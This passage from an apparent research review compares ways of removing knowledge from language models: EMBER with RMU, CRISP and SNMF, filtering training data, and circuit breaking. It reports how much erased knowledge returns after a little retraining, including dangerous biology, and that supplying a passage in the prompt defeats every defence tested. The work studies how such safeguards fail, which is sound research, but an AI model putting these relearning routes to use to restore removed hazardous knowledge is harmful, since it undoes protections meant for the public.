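EMBER was tested on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and the Second World War, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It was combined with three methods that edit MLP layers. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for the target texts towards random ones, CRISP trains the model to suppress features that are active on those texts, and SNMF projects the concept's features out of the weights. The test for relearning consisted of training each edited model on a small set of paragraphs about the concept and questioning it again.

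The table shows Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, including the general-knowledge test MMLU. Guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Concept, after erasure | Concept, after relearning | Similar topics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% | – | 92.4% | 65.0% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 78.0% | 62.2% |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 81.6% | 62.0% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 76.6% | 59.3% |
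| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 76.4% | 60.4% |

RMU reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so questioning alone would have made it look like a complete success. But most of the knowledge came back after a little training. Adding EMBER barely changed RMU's score before this training but lowered its relearning score by 23 points. As with Elazar and Goldberg's encoders, the remaining information was detectable only by testing after further training.

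SNMF with EMBER resisted relearning best, but it also made the model less accurate on similar topics, such as other fantasy novels when the target was Harry Potter. That accuracy fell by 16 points, and when the model had to write its own answers, it fell from 79.3% to 56.1%. RMU and CRISP used alone did even more damage on this second test, so EMBER improves the trade-off, but the loss is still considerable.

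Suslik and colleagues also checked that the direction of the edit mattered. Used alone, EMBER lowered Llama's accuracy on the concept to 45.8%. Random noise scaled to match EMBER's edits and added to the same tokens' embeddings lowered it only to 76.9%.

The edits affected at most 174 tokens in Llama, or 0.14% of its vocabulary, but some of those tokens have ordinary uses. After Valentine's Day was erased, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose, but its answer to a request for a romantic film ended in a repetitive loop. Erasing Harry Potter from Gemma left its knowledge of Prince Harry intact. Suslik and colleagues edited only tokens from English text and warn that the same knowledge would remain accessible in other languages.

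A higher score after retraining is also hard to interpret, because the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned the material again. Comparison with a model that never had the knowledge would help to distinguish the two.

### Knowledge the model never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The stricter of their two filters removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

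O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing subject. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, usually failed within several hundred steps.

Smaller studies support the comparison but differ on the size of the advantage. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia. After RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, while models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, those trained with whole documents filtered out needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as those treated with RMU, while those trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times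 as many.

Filtering also doesn't guarantee that knowledge stays out of a model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with about one billion parameters. The model needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical articles to match an unfiltered model's predictions on such articles. Applying RMU to the filtered model raised the number of tokens needed to only 0.15 million. They had more success when they interrupted pretraining at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens, which is still only 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining.

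These token counts cannot be compared across studies because the models, subjects and training settings differ. The last two studies also base their threshold on how well a model predicts specialist text, which may improve as the model picks up the style of the articles, before it learns many facts. Still, in the three direct comparisons, it was harder to teach a model knowledge it had never learned than to restore knowledge that a developer had removed.

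The same seems to hold for image generators. *Pristine Models* (2026) isolates unwanted concepts during training, and reports that this removed the target concept more completely than UCE did and preserved more of the other concepts. But developers can filter or isolate only what they know in advance they will want to remove, so later restrictions still require unlearning.

Researchers sometimes avoid the cost of pretraining by teaching a finished model invented facts and then removing them. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) shows that this can mislead. Models that handle both images and text forgot invented people and landmarks much faster than real ones learned in pretraining, probably because the invented facts had fewer connections to other knowledge.

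### Why a linear guarantee does not prevent relearning

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which has a similar aim to attribute erasure. It trains a model to make its internal vectors for harmful text lie at right angles to the original ones, which is meant to erase all linearly encoded information about that text. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering when the researchers only questioned the models, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, unrelated to dangerous biology, quickly undid it. The same training had no such effect on the filtered models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise finds that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after training on harmless data.

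Circuit breaking has no proof like LEACE's, so its failure does not contradict the equal-means theorem. Such a proof would not have helped, because the theorem concerns a fixed set of vectors. Training changes the weights that produce those vectors, so the class means can move apart again. Concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer, has the same limitation, and anyone who has the model's weights can also run the model without the erasers.

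Erasing an attribute differs from unlearning knowledge even when the erasure is perfect. If a hospital shares only vectors that are independent of whether a patient has a chest tube, no recipient can train a model to recover that information from them. But a language model can relearn any fact from a text that contains it, so unlearning can only make relearning harder.

Sometimes the model does not need to relearn the fact. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences worked once the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage.
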